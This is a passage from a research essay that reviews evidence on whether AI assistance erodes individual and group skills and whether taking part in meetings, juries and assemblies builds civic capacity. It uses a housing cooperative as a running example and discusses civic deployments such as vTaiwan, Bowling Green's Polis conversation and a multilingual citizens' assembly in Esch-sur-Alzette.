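Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of people using the assistant. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to check or repair their work, took the longest and averaged 24 per cent. The seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, nearly as high as the average for people without AI. These groups are far too small to rank the methods, but the pattern resembles the one among people who asked for hints about fractions.

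Shen and Tamkin expect people to lose more skill with AI agents than with chatbots, because chatbot users at least have to work out what to ask. Meeting assistants that post minutes or answers unprompted don't require this either.

A trial in Turkish high schools gives stronger evidence about how the kind of help matters, because researchers rather than pupils chose it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some pupils an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for mathematics practice and others a version that offered hints designed by teachers. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems but did 0.19 standard deviations worse on a later exam taken without it. The hints removed at least part of this harm. An assistant's design can therefore reduce the harm without relying on users' self-discipline.

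### Why some learners do better with AI

Contractor and Reyes found that AI helped people learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test they took immediately afterwards without it, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. Some students cheated on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could explain up to a third of the immediate gain.

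By one calculation, AI raised learning by an average of 0.18 standard deviations across 13 randomised experiments, though results varied widely and the gains often came from systems that acted as coaches. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) found no overall effect on learning in an experiment with 572 students. So AI does not, as a general rule, make people learn less.

How people used their time may explain much of the disagreement. The students in Contractor and Reyes's study spent about as long on the task with AI as without it, but with AI they drafted less and read more. They were in a laboratory with little else to do, however, and Contractor and Reyes warn that students elsewhere often use AI to finish sooner.

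Pupils who use AI for homework can lose the skills it exercises for them. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. After pupils adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18 per cent and they finished homework 30 per cent faster, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20 per cent within six months. The full fall in entrance-exam scores took about two years to appear. The study compared pupils who adopted AI at different times and didn't assign it at random, so other changes that coincided with adoption could explain part of the fall in scores.

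The cooperative's members resemble the pupils more than the undergraduates because they can go home when the work is done. A chair who wants them to learn from an AI-assisted meeting would probably do better to keep the meeting the same length and change what members do in it.

### Losing a skill one already had

None of those experiments tested whether experts get worse. The best-known evidence that they do comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the 648 procedures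 they performed without AI. This is a fall of six points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

A drop of that size would matter to patients, and chance would not easily produce it. It is less clear whether the doctors had lost skill, because the AI wasn't assigned at random. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises several objections published by other doctors. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study didn't report how long doctors spent examining each patient. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become worse at seeing them.

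A smaller colonoscopy study suggests the opposite for beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and concluded that those who trained with AI later performed better on their own. Six doctors are too few to settle the question, but an AI that points out something a trainee has missed may teach the trainee to see it.

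Aviation provides longer-term evidence, because pilots have worked with automation for decades. Margondai and colleagues cite research by Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that pilots' manual flying skills stayed largely intact but their thinking had suffered. Pilots were worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more.

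If chairing is similar, someone who hasn't done it for two years could still open a meeting, follow an agenda and call a vote, but she might be slower to notice that the treasurer and the pensioner are arguing about different things. She would need that skill most when the software failed or misinterpreted the discussion. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, traces this problem to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that people who no longer do routine work are badly prepared to take over when automation breaks down.

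Accountants at one firm relied on software to record and report the value of assets such as equipment. When managers discontinued the software, the accountants struggled to do the work by hand, as UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024) describes, and the firm's clients suffered significant disruption. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines what the firm had lost and how it recovered.

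In a later analysis, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), the same researchers blame the skill loss on complacency among workers and managers, who had paid less attention to what the software was doing, to their own competence and to whether the results were right. They warn that both groups may fail to notice such a decline while it is happening. This is a single case with no comparison firm, but it covers ordinary office work over a long period, which the experiments don't.

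### Judging the news with and without a chatbot

The closest test of a civic skill looked at how well people tell real news from fake. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged four headlines with pictures, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new ones alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it, but accuracy on the new headlines they judged alone was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

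The start of each session is a better test of whether people lost the skill than the end, because they judged the first four headlines before speaking to the chatbot that day. Accuracy on those headlines fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which is within the range of chance. If people had forgotten how to spot fakes, they should have been clearly worse at the start as well. Rani and colleagues think short-term reliance or tiredness explains at least part of the fall at the end. The study also had no group that did the same tests without AI, so boredom with the task could have caused some of it.

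The firmer finding is that people learned nothing measurable from a month of being corrected. Many thought they had learned something. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as having started sceptical and grown more confident in the AI, and one of them said it had "taught me how to identify true information". Members of a cooperative who feel that an assistant is making them better at judging an installer's claims could likewise be wrong.

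People tended to be better at detecting fakes on their own after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions. Rani and colleagues tested many features of the conversations, so this correlation could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the results for hints in mathematics.

### Calculators, writing and other earlier tools

The record mostly favours mental tools, although people have worried since Plato's complaint about writing that such tools weaken the mind. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. An analysis of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults found that people who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This second result is weaker than its size suggests, because people in cognitive decline may stop using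 the technology. Satellite navigation is an exception, since habitual users had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years.

Groups also used tools before AI. A minute book records what members would otherwise have to remember, and few people think associations were better governed before they kept minutes.

Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might differ from earlier tools because writing and calculators took over storage and arithmetic but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas a language model can do the composing. They call this a hypothesis with limited support, which seems right. A pupil with a calculator also usually has a teacher who then sets harder problems, but nobody does this for the cooperative when AI takes over writing its minutes.

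### From members to groups

A group could lose more skill than its members do, or less, because some abilities belong to the group as a whole. One is knowing who knows what. *The Architecture of AI Transformation* (2025) links this knowledge to a broader theory of organisations, in which people act intelligently together by paying close attention to how their work fits with everyone else's. Both the knowledge and the attention depend on members dealing with one another, which they would do less if software passed messages between them.

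When a task needs only one capable person, having several protects a group against losing the skill, but less so if their abilities decline together. Suppose five members of the cooperative have experience of chairing, and after two years without practice each has an even chance of still being able to handle a difficult meeting. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them can do it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a single experienced chair. An assistant that takes over chairing deprives all five of practice at once, so their skills might fade together and the true figure could be much nearer 50 per cent.

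Members can also correct one another's misjudgements. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 80 teams diagnosing simulated patients, in which students were more confident than their diagnoses justified. Talking as a team narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but didn't close it. Similarly, if one member has come to trust AI summaries too much, another who read the original comments may be able to correct them.

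Other abilities work only if nearly everyone exercises them. One example is the cooperative's norm of criticising the budget and not the treasurer. If each of the 40 members has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to it in a heated meeting, the probability that nobody breaks it is only 13 per cent. The norm lasts because somebody objects when a member breaks it, and newcomers learn it by seeing that happen. Software that softened insults before anyone read them would spare the treasurer's feelings, but newcomers would never see a neighbour object.

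Turnover makes this worse. Suppose five of the 40 members, chosen at random, move out each year and new ones replace them. Four years after the cooperative adopts an AI facilitator, only about 23 members will remember an unassisted meeting, and after eight years about 14. The group will have lost much of its experience although nobody has forgotten anything. Never-skilling among newcomers thus adds up to deskilling for the cooperative, so evidence that adults keep their old skills is less reassuring about groups than it seems. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues similarly that companies that replace staff with AI may later find they have stopped training successors. The paper draws mostly on software development and doesn't test its argument on a group.

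A group can also lose the variety that makes it worth consulting. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, who found that people working with an AI can lose knowledge the AI lacks without noticing. Each person may decide better, but a committee of such people has less knowledge to pool. If the treasurer, the pensioner and the woman in flat 9 all get their facts about boilers from the same chatbot, each will have less to add to what the others know.

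Nobody appears to have tested directly whether groups lose skills that an AI exercises for them. A direct test would compare groups with a shared history that use an AI for months and then manage without it to similar groups that never had one. The experiments on fractions, puzzles and code removed the AI but studied people working alone, while those on charities and job candidates studied groups of strangers who met once. Krakauer's question about what remains when the tool goes away therefore has a partial answer for individuals and almost none for groups. The accounting firm case comes closest, but its accountants had professional training to fall back on, unlike most volunteers who chair a housing cooperative.

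## Whether taking part in decisions builds the capacity to govern

If the cooperative's members learn little from their meetings, they lose little when software takes over the work. Tocqueville, Mill and Pateman all thought people learn to govern by governing, but none of them tested this experimentally. Researchers have since changed how people meet at work and checked whether former jurors vote, but they have mostly measured attitudes and turnout, which are easier to record than the ability to settle a dispute between neighbours.

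### Letting workers speak

*Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority* (Wu and Paluck, 2020) reports two field experiments in which the researchers randomly chose which work groups held discussions. The first was in a Chinese textile factory, where 65 sewing groups (1,752 workers, nearly all women) started each day with a 20-minute lecture from their supervisor. In some groups, a research assistant replaced the lecture with a discussion once a week for six weeks. Workers talked about problems and ways of working, then announced their own production goals, while the supervisor listened silently. In the other groups, an assistant silently observed the usual lecture.

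The researchers surveyed the workers four weeks after the last of these meetings.

| Average on a six-point scale | Groups that held discussions | Groups that had lectures |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to authority | 3.87 | 4.23 |
| Belief that the world is just | 3.86 | 4.10 |
| Perceived conflict between managers and workers in China | 3.55 | 3.29 |
| Interest and participation in politics | 4.06 | 3.80 |
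| Participation in family and social life | 4.54 | 4.41 |

All five differences were statistically significant. The workers who had held discussions also had a higher opinion of their own factory's management, and they saw no more conflict between rich and ordinary people than the other workers did. They seem to have become more willing to question authority without becoming more negative in general.

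The second experiment involved 172 administrative staff in 32 departments of an American university. This time, supervisors led the discussions themselves, after training in how to listen. Two weeks after the meetings ended, staff in those departments were less deferential and less inclined to think the world is just, although the statistical evidence was much weaker than in the factory experiment. Wu and Paluck didn't ask these staff about politics or family life.

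It is surprising that two hours of discussion over six weeks could change attitudes that psychologists often treat as part of personality. The research team that ran the factory meetings also collected the surveys, so some workers may have given answers they thought the team would welcome. The workers' greater participation in politics and family life is also self-reported. The survey didn't cover whether any group had become better at making decisions. A member of the cooperative who gained the same confidence might challenge the treasurer's figures, which is part of governing, but might be no better at chairing the discussion that followed.

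### Jurors who deliberated and jurors who couldn't

People who volunteer for committees tend to be public-spirited already, so researchers can't easily tell what the committees taught them. Juries avoid much of this problem because courts summon jurors, who have almost no control over whether their trial runs to the end. In *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*, Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2008) used this as a natural experiment. They collected court records on 13,237 jurors in eight American counties, matched 8,614 of them to official voting records, and compared those who had deliberated with those whose trial had stopped early, for example because the parties settled.

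The table shows the difference in later turnout, in percentage points, between each kind of juror and jurors whose trial stopped early. Infrequent voters are those who had voted in fewer than half of the elections before their jury service.

| | Infrequent voters, criminal trial | Infrequent voters, civil trial | Frequent voters, criminal trial | Frequent voters, civil trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
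| Jury reached a verdict | +4.3 | +2.0 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Jury couldn't agree | +6.8 | −11.1 | +3.6 | −1.3 |
| Alternate, who watched but didn't deliberate | +2.2 | 0.0 | +3.0 | −4.2 |

Only the +4.3 and the +6.8 were statistically significant, and the +4.3 passed only a lenient threshold, at which one in ten comparisons would look significant by chance. The −11.1 is smaller than its standard error, so it isn't evidence of an effect in either direction. In a separate sample from King County, Washington, deliberating raised later turnout among infrequent voters by 4.4 points, at the same lenient threshold. *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (Gastil, Deess and Weiser, 2002), an earlier pilot with 794 criminal jurors, found a difference of about 10 points. Deliberating therefore seems likely to raise turnout slightly among people who seldom vote. The effect also seems to last, since half of the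 jurors in the eight-county study had at least five years of voting records after their service.

The pilot counted members of hung juries among those with an "inconclusive" experience, and concluded that participation leads to more participation only when a group reaches a result. The larger study contradicted this. Hung juries deliberated for nine hours on average, compared with three and a half for juries that reached a verdict, and their members' turnout rose at least as much. If the same is true of the cooperative, its members may still learn something from an evening that ends without a heating plan.

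In the pilot, the length of deliberation had no detectable effect, but turnout rose by about two points for each additional charge the jurors had to consider. The larger study found a similar but smaller increase among infrequent voters. Jurors may therefore learn from the number of decisions they have to make rather than from how long they deliberate.

The difference between criminal and civil juries gives another clue. Hans, Gastil and Feller (2014), in *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury*, reanalysed the civil cases and found that jurors did vote more afterwards if their jury had 12 members or had to be unanimous. In earlier experiments, mock juries that had to be unanimous discussed the facts more thoroughly and drew out people with minority views. A civil jury that needs only a majority can stop listening once it has enough votes, as the cooperative's 30 supporters could.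 But Hans and colleagues looked at several features of civil trials after finding no overall effect, and places that require unanimity may differ in other ways, so this result is only suggestive.

### Surveys and self-selection

Before the factory experiment, researchers who studied participation at work mostly asked employees how much say they had and compared the answers with their political attitudes. Wu and Paluck describe the results as mixed support for the idea that having a say at work makes people more democratic.

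Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. Suppose 10 of the cooperative's 40 members serve on committees, and nine of those 10 (90 per cent) vote in local elections, compared with 15 of the other 30 (50 per cent). Committee work could have caused the whole 40-point gap, or none of it if the nine already voted before they joined. The same doubt applies to employees, because confident people may choose jobs that give them a say, or notice opportunities to speak that their colleagues miss.

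Attitudes can also affect how much people get out of deliberating. Gastil, Black and colleagues (2008), in *From group member to democratic citizen*, concluded that serious face-to-face talk can strengthen jurors' confidence in other citizens and in public institutions. But in at least one of their two studies, nearly every civic attitude they measured predicted how jurors experienced the deliberation. A survey taken only afterwards couldn't separate what people learned from the attitudes they already had.

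### What lasts after an assembly

Organisers of citizens' assemblies and Deliberative Polls hope that participants will go home better citizens. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed 523 registered American voters for over a year after America in One Room, a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019 where they discussed five national issues in moderated groups of about 13. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same surveys but didn't attend.

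Over the weekend, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 20 of the 26 most polarised proposals. Ten months later, most of this movement had disappeared. By then, participants had returned to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), their average position was 4.14 before the weekend, 3.87 just after it and 4.05 ten months later.

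Their interest in politics lasted longer. Ten months later, participants were more likely than the control group to follow the campaign closely, to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They hadn't become more likely to know this during the weekend, so they probably learned it on their own afterward. Fishkin and colleagues estimate that closer attention to the campaign raised the share intending to vote by about 2.5 percentage points, and that greater confidence in their own opinions raised it by about one.

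At the start, the control group was slightly more conservative than the participants, and its share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points higher. A year later, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. That is a suspiciously large effect for one weekend. Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for demographic differences and showed that survey dropout didn't explain the gap, but people willing to spend a weekend debating politics with strangers may differ from others in ways the surveys didn't measure.

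In 2021, Van der Does and Jacquet reviewed the research on such lasting effects in other assemblies and judged the evidence for most of these effects tentative, because there were still few studies.

### Mansbridge's doubts

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who is sympathetic to participatory democracy and has spent much of her career studying it, wrote in her 1999 essay *On the Idea That Participation Makes Better Citizens* that she believed the idea but couldn't prove it, and that nobody else could either. She thought participation changes people's character too slowly and subtly for social scientists' instruments to detect. Gastil and colleagues quote her later remark that participation is likely to spread from one forum to another, but that this is "hard to demonstrate". They add that Pateman, one of the idea's strongest supporters, had come to doubt that anyone would ever settle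 the question.

The jury research was partly an answer to such doubts. An article in The Jury Expert describes it as a way to settle a wager over whether jury service has any civic effect. The article concedes that voting isn't the best way to understand civic engagement, but argues that official records can at least show whether an effect exists. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve Mansbridge's main doubt. Turnout rose in some groups of jurors, but nobody knows whether those jurors became fairer, more patient or better at working out a compromise.

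Several null results count against the broad claim that taking part makes people better citizens. Jury service had no detectable effect on people who already voted regularly. If committee work is similar, members who have never run the cooperative's meetings would gain more from doing so than the three people who always run them. Wu and Paluck also note that aid organisations have had uneven success in founding new citizen-led institutions in developing countries. They suspect that people learn more from changes to a group they already belong to, as in the factory, than from a newly created one. On that view, people would probably learn more from taking part in a housing cooperative than in a one-off consultation.

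People might also learn the wrong lesson from meetings. Gastil and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it by Mansbridge, which found that deliberation can make people anxious or have little civic effect. In King County, the researchers scored jurors' experiences on a five-point scale, based on how interesting they found the trial and how it compared with their expectations. Among infrequent voters, each additional point was associated with turnout almost four percentage points higher. This suggests that a dull or frustrating trial does less good than an absorbing one, but not necessarily that it does harm. Only about 5 per cent of the jurors said their service was worse than they had expected, so the study includes too few bad experiences to show whether they make people cynical.

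If the chair of a cooperative invites objections every year but always ignores them, members may reasonably conclude that objecting is pointless. Anyone who wants to keep AI out of such meetings so that members can learn from them would first have to make sure that objections are considered.

### Which part of a meeting teaches people

AI takes over only some parts of a meeting, so it matters which part people learn from. They might learn from having real power, exchanging reasons face to face, running the process or being heard. The main studies combined these elements differently.

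| | Factory meetings | Criminal juries | America in One Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real power | Only over one's own production goal | Yes | No |
| Reasons given face to face | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Running the process | No, a researcher led | Yes, inside the jury room | No, moderators led |
| Being heard | Yes, with the supervisor listening | Yes, by other jurors | Yes, by people from other parties |
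| Main change afterwards | Less deference to authority | Higher turnout among infrequent voters | More attention to politics |

In two of the three settings somebody else ran the discussion, and participants still became more engaged or less deferential. This suggests that members can gain confidence in a meeting they don't run, which supports the case for an AI facilitator. But the researchers didn't test whether anybody had learned to run a meeting. Members probably need practice to get better at chairing, and no result here suggests that they could learn it by watching software do it.

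Power doesn't seem essential either, at least for changing attitudes, since the factory workers had very little, but it may strengthen the effect. Gastil and colleagues suspect that jury service affects people partly because jurors have real authority over somebody's fate, and they doubt that every public meeting would have as much effect. AI doesn't change the members' formal power, but members who approve every draft it produces use little of that power.

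The evidence on exchanging reasons is mixed. Alternate jurors hear the whole trial but miss the deliberation, so comparing them with jurors who reached a verdict should show what deliberation adds. Among infrequent voters on criminal juries, turnout rose by 2.2 points for alternates and 4.3 points for those who deliberated, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Involve's *Changing Hats*, a review of evidence on public dialogues, concludes that private thought is probably as important as talking to others when participants change their opinions. This is limited support for tools that let people reflect alone, because changing one's mind about an issue is different from learning to deal with someone who disagrees. Solitary reflection also did not detectably improve the discussions in Li and colleagues' experiment.

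Being heard is the explanation with the most direct support. *Having a voice in your group* lists it, along with sharing information and seeing other people's perspectives, among the possible reasons why participation changes behaviour. In the factory, workers whose groups held discussions also became 10.6 per cent more productive, and the gain lasted for nine weeks after the experiment. According to the abstract of a talk by Wu, posted by the University of Virginia, the gain came from how often people spoke in their group, not from the information they exchanged or the goals they set. The researchers' field notes are consistent with this, because they recorded no new information about the work coming out of the discussions. This evidence is about productivity, and the researchers did not randomly assign how often workers spoke, so it only suggests an explanation for the changes in political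 attitudes.

If that explanation is right, a summary could remove the part of the meeting that matters. If software had sent the supervisor an accurate digest of the sewing workers' comments, the supervisor would have learned just as much, but no worker would have spoken up while someone with power over her had to listen. Similarly, when the pensioner in the cooperative types her objection into the Habermas Machine, the treasurer never has to listen to her. Translation and speaking timers, by contrast, help people to be heard.

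### Practising with AI

AI could also give people more practice. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which people practise writing proposals that others could accept. For the platform, an AI interviewed 90 Americans by voice about the minimum wage and about whether companies should hire domestic applicants first. A user drafts a policy on either issue, and a language model predicts how strongly each interviewee would support it. The user can click on an interviewee to hear about a minute of that person's recording, then revise the draft and see how the predicted support changes. Unlike the Habermas Machine, Agora has the user write the compromise.

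In a trial with 44 university students, all of them drafted policies and saw the predicted support, but only some could find out who the interviewees were and hear their reasons. Those students rated their understanding of other people's views at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.72 for the rest. Their texts also acknowledged opposing views more often, with an average score of 0.59 compared with 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two groups did not differ significantly in how specific or well justified their texts were, or in how they rated their own problem-solving.

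Both groups ended up with similar predicted support, roughly 70 to 75 per cent. Students who couldn't hear any reasons got there partly by being vague. One described adding "more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". The researchers had offered a bonus for the most popular proposals, which gave students a reason to be vague. If a cooperative trained its members this way, they might get better at writing statements that avoid objections but are too vague to act on.

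The predictions could mislead people too. They matched the interviewees' actual positions 82 per cent of the time on the two original proposals, but the researchers had no real answers to compare with the predictions for the students' new drafts. One student added a subsidy for small businesses and found that the model "acted like it never existed". A real shopkeeper might have reacted differently, and a student who trusted the model could learn the wrong lesson about compromise.

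A larger gap in the evidence is that the students wrote the scored texts while using Agora. Those with the recordings had other people's views in front of them, so it isn't surprising that they mentioned them more. The scores measure how well students do with the tool, and the experiments on fractions and homework suggest that such performance may not last once the help is gone. Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single session and don't know whether the gains persist or improve face-to-face discussion. They present Agora as preparation for talking to people, not as a substitute.

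Ravi and colleagues could test this much as Li and colleagues tested their chatbot, by having users talk to one another without AI. Some weeks after using Agora, students would try to write a proposal on a new issue with people who disagree with them, without the software. A comparison group would do the same task after spending 30 to 45 minutes arguing with classmates instead of using Agora, and Agora would have to prepare students at least as well as those arguments did.

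## What civic deployments have shown

Experiments can compare groups with and without AI, but participants rarely have to live with what they decide. Governments, cities and a political party have used AI or similar software on questions that affect people's lives. Most published accounts of these projects come from people who ran them or supplied the software, so their participation figures are more trustworthy than their claims of success.

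| Project | Who took part | What the software did | What people did themselves | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber, 2015 | Thousands of volunteers online | Mapped votes on participants' statements | Wrote statements and held an open meeting | New rules, then years of dispute |
| Bowling Green, 2025 | 7,890 volunteers online, about 100 in working groups | Mapped votes and sorted 3,940 ideas into topics | Working groups wrote recommendations | A long-term plan with nine priorities |
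| Esch-sur-Alzette, 2026 | About 40 residents chosen by lottery | Transcribed, translated and summarised discussions | Argued, drafted, revised and voted | Recommendations to the city |
| Digital Democracy Lab, 2024 | About 70 people in four cities | Answered questions the group had agreed on | Negotiated each question and criticised the answer | No decision |
| Team Mirai, 2026 | Voters who used the party's chatbot | Explained policies and collected suggestions | Party chose which concerns to take up | 11 seats in parliament |

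### How vTaiwan lost its influence

After the 2014 mass protests known as the Sunflower Movement, Taiwan's government asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, for a way to consult the whole country, which led to the vTaiwan process. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* dates the process's first test to August 2015, on how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. Participants voted on one another's statements in Polis, without help from a language model.

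g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* counts more than 4,000 participants over four weeks. That is about twice the number in the Polis vote data, perhaps because it includes people who looked without voting. Their contributions set the agenda for an open meeting, so people still had to argue about what the map showed. vTaiwan's rules, as the Computational Democracy Project describes them, also require officials from the responsible agencies to take part.

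Democracy Technologies reports that the two camps came to agree that Uber should compete with taxi firms on equal terms, and that this agreement informed the government's new regulations. But the agreement left open who would have to change, and the dispute continued. In December 2016, the legislature raised fines on Uber drivers to the highest in the world, according to FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017). Uber suspended its app in Taiwan the following February. It later came back, but Focus Taiwan's *No compromise reached in 'Uber Clause' consultations* (2019) reported that the company and the transport ministry still couldn't agree on a rule that would ban its way of operating. Uber eventually agreed to serve taxi fleets under a government scheme.

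By g0v's count, vTaiwan had discussed 26 cases by February 2018, and 80 per cent of them had led to decisive government action. Its use then declined. Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, as saying that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. He said this was because the government didn't have to adopt the results, so legislators didn't take them seriously. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* adds that the government could refuse to discuss a topic. The process also had several demanding stages, which gave educated and tech-savvy people an advantage.

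Other platforms have had the same trouble. Noveck reports that Madrid's site for citizens' proposals attracted almost half a million sign-ups and 28,000 proposals, but only one proposal became policy.

Volunteers now run vTaiwan without direct government support, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. The Computational Democracy Project's page names a government unit as the operator, which probably describes an earlier arrangement. The volunteers can still run the process, but ministers don't have to listen to them. This counts against the view that preserving a group's skills is enough. Members of the cooperative are better placed because they also make the decisions they deliberate about.

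### A million votes in Bowling Green

Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, has about 150,000 residents and expects 233,000 by 2050. The county's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes how officials prepared for this growth. They held a workshop for about 40 local leaders in 2023, and by the end of 2024 roughly 100 volunteers were meeting monthly in eight groups to discuss subjects such as housing and public health. In February and March 2025, anyone in the area could join "What Could BG Be?", a month-long Polis conversation organised with Google's Jigsaw unit.

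Polygraph's public report on the results, *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes, or about 131 votes each. The site had 3,940 ideas, so the average participant voted on about 3 per cent of them, and the average idea received about 263 votes. In Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, Doug Gorman, the county's elected leader, welcomed the more than 80 per cent positive feedback on redeveloping the riverfront. That percentage describes only the people who voted on the riverfront ideas, who may have been a small fraction of participants.

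Participants were also a small and self-selected part of the population. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* says their number was equivalent to one in ten Bowling Green residents, but the conversation was open to the whole county, and they made up about one in 20 of its residents. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) argues more generally that AI can help organisers understand participants better but can't make the participants more representative of everyone affected. The pollster Scott Rasmussen has since tried to fix this. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* reports that he recruited about 2,500 randomly chosen Americans for a national conversation modelled on Bowling Green's.

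Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* shows that Jigsaw's tool, Sensemaker, processed the ideas only after voting had closed, so its summaries can't explain the high turnout. An outreach campaign and an easy website probably did more to raise it. France collected 1.9 million online contributions to its Great National Debate in 2019, before such language models existed. AI helps when there are too many contributions for anyone to read. Sensemaker sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and measured agreement on them. Google Cloud says this saved 28 days of work. It also says that 83 per cent of surveyed residents thought the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan, but the survey result doesn't show whether it did.

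Moderators still had to judge which residents' statements added enough to keep. With a week left, they had cut about 5,500 submissions to nearly 3,500, mainly to remove repetition, according to *BG 2050* in the Bowling Green Daily News.

The eight volunteer groups then reviewed the results together, combined them with their own ideas and wrote recommendations. The consultancy InnoEngine merged these into a plan with nine priorities, which the county's governing body received in April 2026. The plan includes riverfront development and more venues for live performance, both of which had strong support online. Residents may have influenced the plan, but local leaders might have chosen a riverfront scheme anyway. The plan recommends five-year cycles with targets at one and three years, so it is too early to judge how much of it the county will carry out.

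The 100 volunteers spent more than a year discussing the area's future with each other, without delegating the discussion to software. The other participants, nearly 99 per cent of the total, took part by typing and clicking. If anyone in Warren County got better at making decisions together, it was probably the volunteers.

### Forty residents and seven languages

Language was the hardest obstacle for the first citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, a city of 38,000 people in Luxembourg. The assembly met seven times between March and June 2026 to recommend how to improve public spaces. According to *Recommendations & final report* (Anton and Thielen, 2026), the city invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents, and 551 registered. The organisers picked about 40 of these to reflect the city's mix of ages, nationalities, education and neighbourhoods. Anton and Thielen work for Snakke & Co., the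 firm that ran the assembly.

During small-group discussions, a phone on each table ran Dembrane, a platform that transcribes, summarises and translates conversations. Members could pause the recording to speak privately. After each discussion, they checked the AI's analysis with a facilitator and corrected anything it had misrepresented. A facilitator who didn't speak French could then read in English what the French-speaking tables had said. DemocracyNext reports that the assembly worked in seven languages and that members got a summary in their own language at the end of the day, after a facilitator had reviewed it.

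AI made the results of each discussion available to people who couldn't have followed it, but it didn't make arguing across languages easy. The organisers had planned to mix languages at each table, with facilitators and bilingual members translating. DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) reports that constant interpretation slowed the conversation and some members hesitated to speak, so after the first session the facilitators grouped people by language. Most members therefore did their face-to-face arguing with people who shared their language. Human interpreters translated the plenary presentations, and one member relied on her husband to interpret between French and Turkish.

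That is still a large gain in access. *Exploring the (e)quality of a multilingual citizens' assembly* (Verhasselt, 2026) describes an earlier national assembly in Luxembourg that used the country's three official languages without accommodation. A resident who spoke only Portuguese could hardly have taken part.

Members did most of the deliberative work themselves. They toured the city, heard experts and wrote 91 "guiding ideas" about what public spaces should be like. Working in four groups, they turned these into draft recommendations and criticised each other's drafts. City staff then assessed 80 proposed actions and judged 52 feasible as written, 7 feasible with adjustments, 15 unclear and 6 not feasible for now. The staff had no veto, and members decided which proposals to amend, merge, drop or keep before voting.

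In the vote, members could agree, record a minor concern or raise a serious objection. A proposal would fail if more than eight people, or 20 per cent of a 40-member assembly, seriously objected. But only 23 to 28 votes are recorded on each proposal on urban design and governance, so the nine objectors needed to block one would have been 32 to 39 per cent of those voting. The higher share did not affect the results, because none of these proposals drew more than one serious objection. The low counts do suggest that attendance had fallen. Translation had removed one kind of access friction, but some members may have missed the vote because they could not spare five full working days.

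The members handed over their recommendations on 25 June. They asked the city for a written answer to each one, with reasons for any refusal, and for a follow-up meeting before summer 2027. That would at least make it harder for the city to quietly ignore the recommendations, the way Taiwan's legislators could ignore vTaiwan.

### Obstacles added on purpose

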